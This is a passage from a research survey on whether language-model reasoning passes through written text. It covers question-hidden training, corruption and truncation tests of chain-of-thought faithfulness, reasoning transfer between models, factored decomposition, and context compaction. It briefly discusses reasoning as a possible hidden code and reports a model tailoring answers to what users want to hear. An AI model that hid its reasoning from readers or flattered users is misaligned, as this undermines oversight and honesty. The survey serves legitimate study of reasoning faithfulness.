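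Details of the training also affect the size of the accuracy loss. One variant of the question-hidden training, labelled "Unnorm", reached 62.8% on MMLU, which would cut the loss there to 5.9 points. On GSM8K, the variant without the second gradient term came within 1.1 points of the question-visible model. These comparisons favor the question-hidden side because they set the best of several variants against a single question-visible run. Even so, they suggest that about half of the loss on MMLU could come from the training method rather than the missing question.

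The rest of the loss on MMLU has several possible causes. Recall can't fully explain it. Many MMLU questions test recall, so a model that sees the options may recognise the right one without written steps, but the writer also sees the options and could name its choice. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the loss either, because ARC-Challenge has the same format and shows no loss with a third as many tokens. Some MMLU questions are long, and the answerer can compare the options only if the text repeats them. A writer that starts by describing the options may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Raising the token limit, or counting how often the text names an option before it ends, would help test this.

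The figures from before training understate what Llama can do. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing would give 25%. One of its texts for the addition task gives general advice about grouping numbers and reaches the token limit before adding any. Part of the large gains in the table therefore comes from learning to reach an answer within the limit. Mehrafarin and colleagues measured 84.6% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary written reasoning, about 20 points above even the question-visible model here. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but the short limit may have lowered accuracy on this task more than hiding the question did.

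A second model, Qwen3 4B, improved unevenly. Its accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 60.5% on MMLU, but only from 28.3% to 31.7% on SVAMP and from zero to 0.5% on addition, where Llama had reached 98%. These gains show that the training can work on another model, but Viteri and colleagues give no question-visible results for Qwen, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost by hiding the question.

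### Damaged text and other readers

Viteri and colleagues checked that the answer depends on the reasoning by damaging the reasoning text and comparing how much worse each version of the model did. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from the beginning or the end, at five levels of severity. On ARC-Challenge, the question-hidden model lost 25.0 points more than the question-visible one, averaged over all kinds of damage. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On Wikipedia articles, where the model predicts the next part of a passage, the question-hidden model's extra loss in log-probability grew from 0.235 with 20% of the text damaged to 0.981 with all of it damaged.

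One would expect this from the design alone, because when the written reasoning is removed, the question-hidden model has nothing to work from, while the other model can still use the question. The difference therefore measures how useful the question is as a fallback, as well as how much the model relies on its reasoning.

Addition was the exception, where the question-hidden model lost 1.5 points less than the question-visible model. Replacing 20% of the characters destroyed about half of the correct answers in both models. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the contradiction between the intact question and the garbled steps may have confused the question-visible model. Another possible explanation is that a model can't easily add fifteen numbers without writing down running totals, so the question-visible model already depended on its written reasoning and hiding the question changed little.

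Comparing cuts at the beginning and end of the text hints at where the useful content is. On ARC-Challenge, cutting the beginning caused an extra loss of 43.9 points in the question-hidden model, compared with only 6.9 for cutting the end. On GSM8K, cutting the end had the larger effect, 10.5 points against 4.4 for cutting the beginning. The model may tend to name its choice early on science questions and state its result last on arithmetic ones, which would explain the difference, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

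Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. As training went on, the reasoning became better at helping all three predict the correct answer. The paper reports reward curves averaged over three training runs but no accuracy for the other models, so the size of the benefit is unclear. In a similar test on Wikipedia, Llama's scores for text written by Mistral rose along with Mistral's own.

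Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not decode a sophisticated hidden code, so the reasoning must be in ordinary language. This is good evidence against a code that only Llama can read, but weaker evidence that the steps matter, because GPT-2 can also benefit from a text that ends with the answer. One sample text for the addition task includes "The answer is 761", and one from GSM8K ends by stating the result.

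### Transfer between larger models

Three studies from 2026 pass reasoning between more recent models, with up to 70 billion parameters. All three let the second model see the question, so they don't test the bottleneck. But they show what a capable model takes from another model's reasoning, and a design that hides the question depends on that too.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split each reasoning text into ten parts and gave a second model the first part, then the first two, and so on. Two Qwen3 4B models and GPT-OSS-20B wrote the reasoning, and four weaker models read it. With the complete text, the readers came within 0.17 points of the writer's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, averaged over all pairs and both ways of answering. On its own, the weakest reader scores 15.56% on AIME, while the writers score between 70% and 84%.

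Tests with partial texts show how the readers did this. When readers had to answer immediately on AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came once the partial text included the correct number. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.11% came before the number appeared. Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 partial texts that didn't yet contain the answer but had enabled a reader to solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. A language model classified the useful content as a general approach in about 47% of these texts and as concrete progress, such as an equation, in another 47%. Its labels matched the team's in 42 of 50 checked cases.

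The pattern was different on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When readers had to answer immediately, 64.4% of their first correct answers came before the text gave the answer, and some readers did better than others before seeing any reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the readers' own knowledge. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, readers that had to answer immediately first got the whole solution right when the text contained, on average, 82.8% of its parts. For readers that could continue reasoning, the average was 37.7%.

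Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, used another model to remove explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning before passing it on. They tested five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 100 medical calculations. Pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time without any reasoning, and sharing reasoning raised this to as much as 66%. Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% right with no reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it evidently followed the weaker model's reasoning even though it could see the question. OpenThinker-7B went from 18% to 44% with reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B.

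*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) tested four writers with seven readers, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. The readers reached the writer's conclusion on 96.6% of GSM8K questions and 80.5% of questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday knowledge. This agreement may reflect copying, since the prompt told writers to finish with their answer.

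In a second, more informative test, Aggarwal and colleagues had each writer put one serious error into its own reasoning and leave out the final answer. They then gave the result to readers that had solved the question correctly on their own. On GSM8K, the readers switched to a wrong answer 49.2% of the time, whereas a reader that ignored the text and solved the question again would have kept its correct answer. The rate ranged from 15% when DeepSeek-R1 14B was the writer to 77% when Phi4-Reasoning was. However, some of the switches may have come from confusion, since about a quarter of the 925 altered texts on which all three annotators agreed were incoherent.

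### When the text restates the question

The results so far show that models often follow reasoning they are given, but a correct answer from a model that can't see the question doesn't show that it followed the reasoning. The text may restate the question, and the answerer may then solve it again. For the train problem, the writer could pass on "A train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes; find the arrival time." The answerer could reply "16:15" without having read any reasoning steps. This is still a perfect token bottleneck, because the question reached the answerer only through the text.

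*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small models that write an expression, then one intermediate step, then a solution. The solution depends only on the intermediate step in perfect step-by-step reasoning, and only on the original expression in perfect skip-step reasoning. A correct chain looks the same in both cases. Hiding the question removes the original expression, but if the reasoning restates it, the answerer can still skip the steps and work from the restatement.

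Viteri and colleagues' samples include reasoning that restates facts from the question. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds and can grow to ten times the weight of the smallest, and the question is how much more it weighs than the smallest. The trained model begins by repeating both facts in slightly different words. It then divides 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracts 12 from 120 to get 108, and states that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. The answerer could repeat the stated result, do the last subtraction, or start again from the two facts, and it would answer 108 in each case.

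The Wikipedia sample is closer to pure restatement. The trained model's text includes a section labelled "Compressed text" that repeats the opening of the article, which is about apoptosis, a form of cell death. The section drops a few words and breaks off mid-sentence at the same point as the original. The answerer then has to continue the passage much as it would from the original. This is a sensible way to pass on a long text, but the section contains no reasoning for the answerer to follow.

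Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. It takes separate tests to determine whether the answerer used the written steps.

### Separating restatement from reasoning

The simplest control is to keep the restated facts and the request, remove the steps and the result, and measure how often the answerer is still right. Llama 3.1 8B solves few GSM8K problems without written steps, so restatement alone is unlikely to explain a score of 57.1%. The test should still use the trained model, which may have become better at answering in one pass. On MMLU, where a model can often recall the answer, restatement could account for much more of the score.

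The reverse control removes the restatement and keeps the steps. This is harder because steps usually contain the facts they use. For example, "120 / 10 = 12" includes both numbers from the frog problem. A filter that looks for copied sentences, like the one behind *NILE*, would miss both this and the paraphrase at the start of the frog text.

Changing a number in the reasoning gives a clearer result, because each way of reaching the answer then leads to a different answer. The stated answer must be removed first. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that models nearly always give their final answer in the last steps, so even a complete paraphrase of the reasoning would trivially produce the same answer. In the frog text, this means removing the closing sentence and the "108" in the last calculation. The table shows the expected answers.

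| Change to the frog text | If it follows the steps | If it solves the restated problem again |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the restated problem | No steps to follow | 108 |
| Change the smallest frog's weight from 12 to 13 in the steps | 107 | 108 |
| Change 120 to 130 in the restated facts only | 108 | 117 |

Viteri and colleagues' digit test does not separate these cases, because it replaces digits at random throughout the text, including in the restated facts and the result. The altered reasoning in Aggarwal and colleagues' study comes closer because it leaves out the final answer and contains a deliberate error. Repeating that experiment with the question hidden would show how often an answerer follows a faulty step when it could recover the right answer from the restated facts. However, an answerer that notices the conflict between the error and the restated facts may start checking the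 work, even if it would have followed consistent steps without checking them.

Following a faulty step is the strongest evidence that the answerer relies on the steps when it could have solved the question from the restatement alone. If it can't solve the question from the restatement but gets it right after reading the steps, the steps added something, provided the text doesn't state the answer. A weak answerer such as GPT-2 would be useful for this second test because it would fail on most restated problems, but the experimenter would need to remove the stated results and report accuracy as well as reward.

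The experimenter also has to decide whether the answerer may write anything before it answers. In Cheng and colleagues' results on AIME, answerers that could continue the reasoning usually got the right answer from text that did not yet state it, while those that had to reply at once rarely did. If the reasoning restates the question, an answerer that writes its own steps can solve the whole problem itself. One that must answer immediately can do only as much new work as fits into a single forward pass.

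## What happens when a question is split into parts answered in separate contexts?

Factored decomposition splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a fresh context that contains nothing else, and combines the written answers in a final call. Most calls therefore receive much less information about the whole question than an answerer that works from the reasoning alone, which still receives whatever the writer passes on. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether this makes the written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer. They used a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, so their figures describe 2023 technology.

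### One question in five calls

First, the model reads the question and its answer choices and writes a numbered list of subquestions. The model is told that whoever answers a subquestion will not see the original problem, so each one has to make sense by itself. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model leaves a placeholder for that answer.

The software then sends each subquestion that has no placeholder to a new call of the same model. In this call, the model may reason step by step before it marks its final answer, or it may reply "Unknown" if it lacks the context to answer. The answers go back to the first context, where the model fills in the placeholders and lists the remaining subquestions. The two stages alternate until the model signals that it has the information it needs. In the last stage, recomposition, the model reads the original question with all the subquestions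 and their answers, and picks an answer choice.

One of the worked examples in the prompts asks for the maiden name of the woman married to the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The choices are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor. Suppose the user adds, "I think it's James." The calls then look like this:

| Call | What it sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Write and update the subquestions | Question, choices, hint, and answers as they come back | How the other calls worked out their answers |
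| "Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?" | This subquestion | That the question is about a maiden name; the choices; the hint |
| "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" | This subquestion | Why anyone is asking; the choices; the hint |
| "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" | This subquestion | That basketball is involved; the choices; the hint |
| Combine the answers | Question, choices, hint, subquestions and their answers | How the other calls worked out their answers |

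Chain-of-thought decomposition produces almost the same text in a single context. The model writes and answers subquestions one at a time, and then the user asks for the most likely choice. When the model gives Savannah James's maiden name, it can attend to the four choices, the hint and every hidden state it has computed so far.

The difference shows up in what a subanswer can depend on. Write *Q* for the whole question, *q*ᵢ for a subquestion and *a*ᵢ for its answer. In factored decomposition,

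P(*a*ᵢ | *Q*, *q*ᵢ) = P(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ),

so each subquestion is a token bottleneck for its own answer. No such equation holds for the final answer, because the last call reads *Q* directly.

### What isolation cost in accuracy

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: StrategyQA, TruthfulQA, HotpotQA and OpenBookQA. HotpotQA, like StrategyQA, needs several facts per question, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. In both zero-shot and few-shot prompting, the model answers immediately, but in few-shot prompting it is first given 14 solved examples. The three reasoning methods use the same 14 questions as examples.

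| Method | HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77.0% | 82.0% | 71.0% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Few-shot | 77.0% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 74.7% | 79.7% |
| Chain of thought | 87.3% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 86.7% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| Factored decomposition | 83.0% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.3% | 81.8% |

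Factored decomposition scored 4.2 points below chain of thought. Chain-of-thought decomposition, which uses the same format but keeps the subquestions in one context, scored only 0.4 points below, so nearly all of the drop comes from separating the contexts. One reason is that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, got no answer, and then repeated them.

Factored decomposition scored only 2.1 points higher than few-shot answering. This difference could be chance, because with 1,200 questions the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 1.5 points if we treat their scores as independent. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition did worse than answering at once.

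### The faithfulness tests

The team ran two kinds of test. The first damages the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, on the assumption that it should if the model relies on its reasoning. For the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and plotted how often the model still gave its original answer. The score is the area between that curve and a line at 100%, so a higher score means the model needed more of the text. For the corruption test, a separate call put a mistake into one step, the model regenerated the later steps, and the final call answered from the result. They repeated this for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning.

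The second kind of test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In one version, the user suggests a wrong choice. In the other, the correct choice is "A" in every solved example, and the team scores only questions whose correct choice is not "A".

| Test | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | n/a | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
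| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | n/a | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 points | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer "A" | −7.1 points | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Separate contexts explain only part of the corruption result. The rate rises by 24 points from chain of thought to factored decomposition, but 19 of those points already appear in chain-of-thought decomposition, where all the parts share one context. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers therefore seems to affect this rate more than separating the contexts does. The reverse is true of the truncation score, where the question-and-answer format adds less than one point and separate contexts add almost nine more.

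Even that increase may come from the recomposition prompt rather than from isolation. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the subanswers as certainly correct and defer to them entirely, which the other two methods lack. A model that follows this instruction will change its answer when a subanswer changes, even if it would not have done so otherwise. Removing the instruction from factored decomposition, or adding it to chain-of-thought decomposition, could separate the two explanations.

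The rates are also well below what full reliance on the text would produce. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the damaged texts contained an error that should almost certainly have led to a different answer, but the model changed its answer in at most a third of cases.

The suggested-answer test gives the clearest evidence for isolation. Both methods that reason in one context lost more accuracy than the model did when it answered immediately, so reasoning with the hint in view increased the loss. Subtracting the losses from the accuracies in the earlier table leaves chain of thought at 64.7% and factored decomposition at 72.6%. Factored decomposition is therefore about eight points ahead when the user suggests a wrong answer, though it is four points behind on clean questions. The "always A" test shows no clear difference between the three reasoning methods, and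 the team attributes the 2.1-point gain to noise.

### Why hiding the cue helps

When a model answers "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" in a separate context, its input is the same whether or not the user suggested "James" at the start of the conversation, so its distribution of answers is also the same. In a single context, the model can see the hint while it writes every subanswer, and a subanswer biased towards the hint then looks like evidence for it.

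*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in training. The task is to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, of which only the 6 is kept, and adding 1 gives 7. Two small models with the same six-layer design learned from identical records of such calculations. One read the whole record at every step, while the other read only the part it was working on and the results of the inner steps.

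On records up to 595 tokens long, the range used in training, both models got at least 99.6% right. On records 25% to 50% longer than that limit, the isolated model got 99.3% right and the other model got 24.5%. On records more than five times the limit, the isolated model got 76.4% right and the other got 9.7%, which is about what guessing a digit would give.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. The result of an inner step stays visible in the full record, and if it often equals the final answer in the training data, a model can learn to copy it instead of computing the answer. They prove that if the rule a model learns from full records is simpler than any rule that fits the same data from the subproblem alone, the model must answer at least one training subproblem correctly within the full record but wrongly by itself. If it answered them all correctly by themselves, its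 rule would also fit the data from the subproblem alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is more complex.

The gap may also be due to input length. The model that reads everything faces longer inputs than it ever saw in training, while most of the isolated model's inputs stay short. The isolated model's accuracy dropped furthest in the longest group, where some of its inputs exceeded the training range. The length results alone therefore do not show whether isolation helps by blocking shortcuts or by shortening inputs. Within the range of the training data, the isolated model needed fewer examples, but the other model caught up.

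### What the calls that see everything can still do

In factored decomposition, two kinds of call still have the whole question in context. One writes the subquestions, so the user's hint can affect what they ask and how they are phrased. The other combines the answers, but its output can disregard them and follow the hint instead. The hint could have caused factored decomposition's 9.2-point loss through either kind of call. Removing the hint from just one of them would show which matters more.

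One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' samples shows how much the phrasing of subquestions can affect the final answer. The question is "When should you watch out for vampires?", and the first choice is that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The model began each subquestion with "According to common folklore and mythology" or a similar phrase. The isolated calls returned the answers that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night and that the phase of the moon matters. The model combined these answers into a last subquestion about when to watch out, and the isolated call answered "During a new moon", which was not one of the choices. The final call then chose "in dark places". Each isolated call answered the question it received, but the folklore framing had already led away from the first choice.

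Isolation can also remove a cue by accident. In another test, users described themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. The model disagreed with the user in 14.7% of its answers under factored decomposition and 4.7% under chain of thought, while an unbiased model would disagree about 50% of the time. The team does not count this as better faithfulness. The model reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear, and it probably agreed less often under factored decomposition only because the subquestions didn't describe the user.

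Some questions barely split. In the prompt's worked example for "Was Michael Jackson born in the United States?", the only subquestion repeats the question word for word, so the separate context that answers it lacks only the answer choices and any hint.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model that can call itself on a subtask, where the new context starts with only the subtask and returns only its answer. The paper proves that any computable problem can be split this way. The longest context needed can be exponentially shorter than a single written record of the work, though the number of calls may be enormous. In the proof's construction, every context holds the full input plus a few tokens that track the current step. The result therefore shows that the intermediate work can be split into small pieces, but leaves open whether the question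 can be hidden from the calls that do the work.

### Selection-Inference keeps the question from the last call

In an earlier design, *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), the call that writes the final answer does not see the question. The method works on logic problems that come with a list of facts. Each reasoning step uses two calls. The selection call reads the facts and the question and picks the facts to use next. The inference call reads only those facts and writes one conclusion, which is added to the list. After a fixed number of steps, the last conclusion is the answer.

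Suppose the question is "What colour is Greg?" and the list includes "Greg is a lion", "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white". The selector picks the two facts about Brian, and the inference call, which is never given the question, concludes that lions are often white. The selector then picks this conclusion and the fact about Greg, and the inference call concludes that Greg is white.

The selector made up facts when it generated text freely, so the team instead had the model score each fact on the list and took the one with the highest probability. This also limits how much information the selector can pass on. If it picks two facts from a list of ten, its choice carries at most 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 bits. That choice can still affect the answer. If the list also contained a green lion, the choice between the two lions would determine Greg's colour, though a reader could see which lion the selector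 chose. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) builds on the same two calls and keeps the rule that the selector may only pick from the context.

Over ten tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75% with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The direct score is misleadingly low because it counts only exact matches with the expected wording. The same model got 57.31% when it chose from a list of possible answers, although a list also makes guessing easier. The comparison with chain of thought is more informative. Selection-Inference, which isolates its steps, gained 17 points over chain of thought, whereas factored decomposition lost four. The ten tasks supply every fact and need only short deductions, so an inference call loses little by not seeing the question.

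Most of the difficulty is in selection, the part that needs the question. When Creswell and colleagues trained the two parts separately, the inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and still did worse on problems with longer proofs, where an early choice requires planning.

### Accuracy in later systems

Isolated sub-calls are now common in practice. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), a survey, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, hands tasks to subagents that each have their own context window, instructions and permissions. The aim is usually to keep the main context short and uncluttered. The later comparisons below measure accuracy, so they help estimate any accuracy lost to isolation but provide little evidence about whether the 2023 faithfulness results still hold.

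Two studies compared research agents with and without a component that runs in a separate context. In *HyMem* (2026), moving the analysis of subtasks back into the main context lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 58.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions, and from 32.0% to 13.4% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that adding two stages of checking in separate contexts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GAIA from 56.96% to 61.82%. That gain combines the benefit of checking with the benefit of isolation. The study also describes cases in which isolation hurt.

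Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that such gains often come from extra computation. They start from the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that one call makes from *C* for another, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

An ideal reader of the full context could write the messages itself, so it could do at least as well as a reader who sees only the messages. The inequality doesn't cover how well a real model uses a long or confusing context, so the paper also reports tests of four models on two sets of questions that need several facts. Every design had the same limit on reasoning tokens.

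With 1,000 tokens, a single context averaged 41.8%, against 36.9% for a design that splits the question into subtasks and solves them in parallel. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 39.9%. A third design, which sends the full question to several workers with different roles, reached 42.3% with 10,000 tokens. This suggests that splitting the question did more harm than using several contexts, although the two designs also differ in other ways. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, a design that works through the steps in sequence overtook the single context.

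Results also depend on how well the model delegates. *Hermes* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) lets a model assign tasks to fresh copies of itself, each with 8,000 tokens of context. On 238 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 37.1% alone but 16.2% when it could delegate, even though delegation gave it up to seven times as much context in total. After training to delegate, it solved 47.3%. The untrained model solved 41.8% with a single context of 56,000 tokens, the same total.

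After training, however, the model split competition problems much less often, so its advantage did not come mainly from splitting. A delegated task could also be an independent attempt at the whole problem or a check of an earlier solution. The model kept splitting problems in an artificial set, which the team had built to suit different ways of delegating, in some cases by joining unrelated questions. On the whole artificial set, delegation reached 74.0%, against 59.7% for the untrained model with the large single context.

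Stronger models may gain less from splitting. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a system that stores a very long prompt outside the model's context, where the model can examine it with code and call itself on pieces of it. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared versions of this system with and without the sub-calls. The sub-calls helped Qwen3-Coder-480B, but GPT-5 did better without them in most cases, possibly because it already handled long inputs well.

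## What does context compaction pass on, and what does it cost?

Context compaction shortens a context that has already grown long, whereas factored decomposition keeps each context short by dividing the work in advance. When the history nears a limit, the system replaces it with something smaller and the model continues from there. This creates a token bottleneck only if nothing but text survives the replacement. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task, the model's training and what information later steps need.

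### What survives

A restart re-encodes the kept text in a fresh context. This creates a token bottleneck for the discarded reasoning but not for the question, which these systems normally repeat in full. In-place masking, the default in MEMENTO, doesn't create a bottleneck even for the reasoning, because it keeps the summary's old KV entries as well as its words.

Other systems replace the old text with gist tokens, which are vectors that a model has learned to write and read in place of words. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) uses them to compress long inputs and the model's own reasoning as it grows. In one test, the model had to retrieve facts hidden in a long text that had been compressed by a factor of 16. It did substantially better when it could call a tool that restored the original text of a chosen segment to its context. The vectors evidently kept enough information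 to locate the right segment but lost some of its detail.

Compressing the cache adds no new tokens. The software keeps some of the original KV entries and deletes the rest, or stores entries at lower precision. The StreamingLLM method keeps the first tokens and the most recent ones, while H2O keeps those that have received the most attention. As with in-place masking, the remaining entries still reflect the deleted tokens. Most developers of agents (programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out the actions it requests) cannot use such methods. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that these developers usually reach the model through a hosting company and control only the text they send.

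### The restart loop

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, describe a simple version:

1. The model reads the question, writes a stretch of reasoning and then summarises it. In the main training data, each stretch is at most 4,000 tokens long.
2. The program discards the reasoning and starts a new call with the question and the summary.
3. The model continues from the summary and writes a new one, which replaces the old.
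4. The loop ends when the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary, or after ten rounds.

Suppose a model has to count the ways to tile a floor, and the solution needs four cases. In the first call, it works through three of them and writes the summary "Cases 1 to 3 give 14, 9 and 6 ways; case 4 remains." In the second call, it finds 3 ways for case 4 and answers 32, with no record of how it got the 9. If the summary had wrongly given 6 for case 2, the answer would have been 29, and the model could have found the mistake in the second call only by redoing case 2.

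Models learn this loop from examples. Yan and colleagues cut 220,000 existing solutions into segments and had Llama 3.3 70B summarise them, which produced 333,000 training examples.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delethink, a system that passes on part of the model's reasoning word for word instead of a summary. Delethink first stops the model after 8,000 tokens. The next call receives the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model can then write up to 4,000 more before the next restart, so five calls allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. At each restart, the program clears the KV cache and re-encodes the carried tokens.

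At about 17 bits per token, 4,000 tokens can carry up to 68,000 bits, which would be more than enough for most intermediate results. But a result only passes through the bottleneck if the model wrote it down recently, because the program always keeps the end of the text, whatever it contains.

The main reason for restarting is to save computation. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model that reasons for 96,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 GPU with full context, but 7 with restarts.

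### Accuracy against full context

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the original solutions and, separately, on the same solutions in restart format. They tested the resulting models on MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The last column combines all three sets, with every problem counting equally. Each cell lists accuracy with full context first, then with restarts.

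| Model | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.2% → 79.6% | 26.5% → 35.9% | 59.5% → 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5% → 91.3% | 43.9% → 53.0% | 74.8% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1% → 82.3% | 41.4% → 47.5% | 68.5% → 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9% → 93.1% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 82.1% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.2% → 95.8% | 63.5% → 68.2% | 85.7% → 86.9% |

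A model does better after restarts that discard most of its reasoning, partly because the comparison runs had to stop after 16,000 tokens, while a model with restarts could go through ten rounds. The 1.5B model hit this limit on 32% of its attempts at AIME problems. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens increased its full-context accuracy by 2.6 points on MATH500, 2.8 on AIME and 1.9 on GPQA. Restarts had increased accuracy by 4.3, 10.0 and 9.4 points. The limit therefore accounts for more than half of the gain from restarts on MATH500, but only about a quarter on AIME and a fifth on GPQA.

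Long contexts can also be a handicap in themselves. Yan and colleagues note that many models are pre-trained on only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, and that restarts keep them close to that range. A standard method of extending a model's position encoding to longer texts also helped, but less than restarting. If this explanation is right, the benefit of restarting should shrink as models get better at handling long texts. The gains in the table do shrink as models get larger, and on MATH500 the two largest models lost 0.8 and 0.5 points.

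The small models might also have learned something from the summaries in their training data, since a 70B model wrote them, but this seems to matter little. With summaries from a 1.5B model instead, the smallest model scored 79.7% on MATH500 and 32.7% on GPQA, still well above its full-context scores.

### The effect of training for restarts

These comparisons mix the effects of restarts and training, because the models with restarts were also trained for them. To separate the two, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on full-length solutions and then used only prompts to make it restart. Either the model itself or another model wrote the summaries.

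| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 85.54% | 24.79% | 34.69% |
| Restarts without training, own summaries | 83.63% | 26.85% | 26.76% |
| Restarts without training, summaries by Llama 3.3 70B | 84.14% | 26.65% | 31.88% |
| Restarts after training for them | 88.06% | 29.38% | 35.54% |

Without training, restarts lowered scores by 1.9 points on MATH500 and 7.9 on GPQA. The small gain on AIME could be chance, since the test has only 30 problems. Better summaries recovered 5.1 of the 7.9 points on GPQA, so most of that loss came from what the model had failed to write down. Training then more than made up the remaining 2.8 points.

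*InftyThink+*, a follow-up by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), compared the two formats before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The figures below are averages over MATH500, two years of AIME and GPQA Diamond.

| Model and training | Full context | Restarts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuning only | 41.69% | 44.06% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 47.31% | 53.96% |
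| Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuning only | 53.83% | 53.67% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 57.13% | 58.71% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base performed almost equally well with the two formats. Losing the old reasoning barely hurt its performance once it had been trained on the format, and restarts gave an advantage only with reinforcement learning.

Some of that advantage comes from longer reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model wrote about 20,000 tokens per problem with restarts and 14,500 without. When Yan and colleagues tried a reward that favoured fewer rounds, the 1.5B model wrote only 10,700 tokens and still scored 50.58%, more than three points above its full-context counterpart. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 56.66% under the same reward, slightly below its full-context result, so the extra length could account for all of that model's gain from restarts.

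Reinforcement learning also changed the summaries. Before it, replacing the 1.5B model's summaries with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.48% to 32.40%. After it, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.94% to 48.42%. The small model had learned to write summaries that suited the way it continued from them. Whether it had learned which results it needs later or had picked up conventions that another writer would not follow cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

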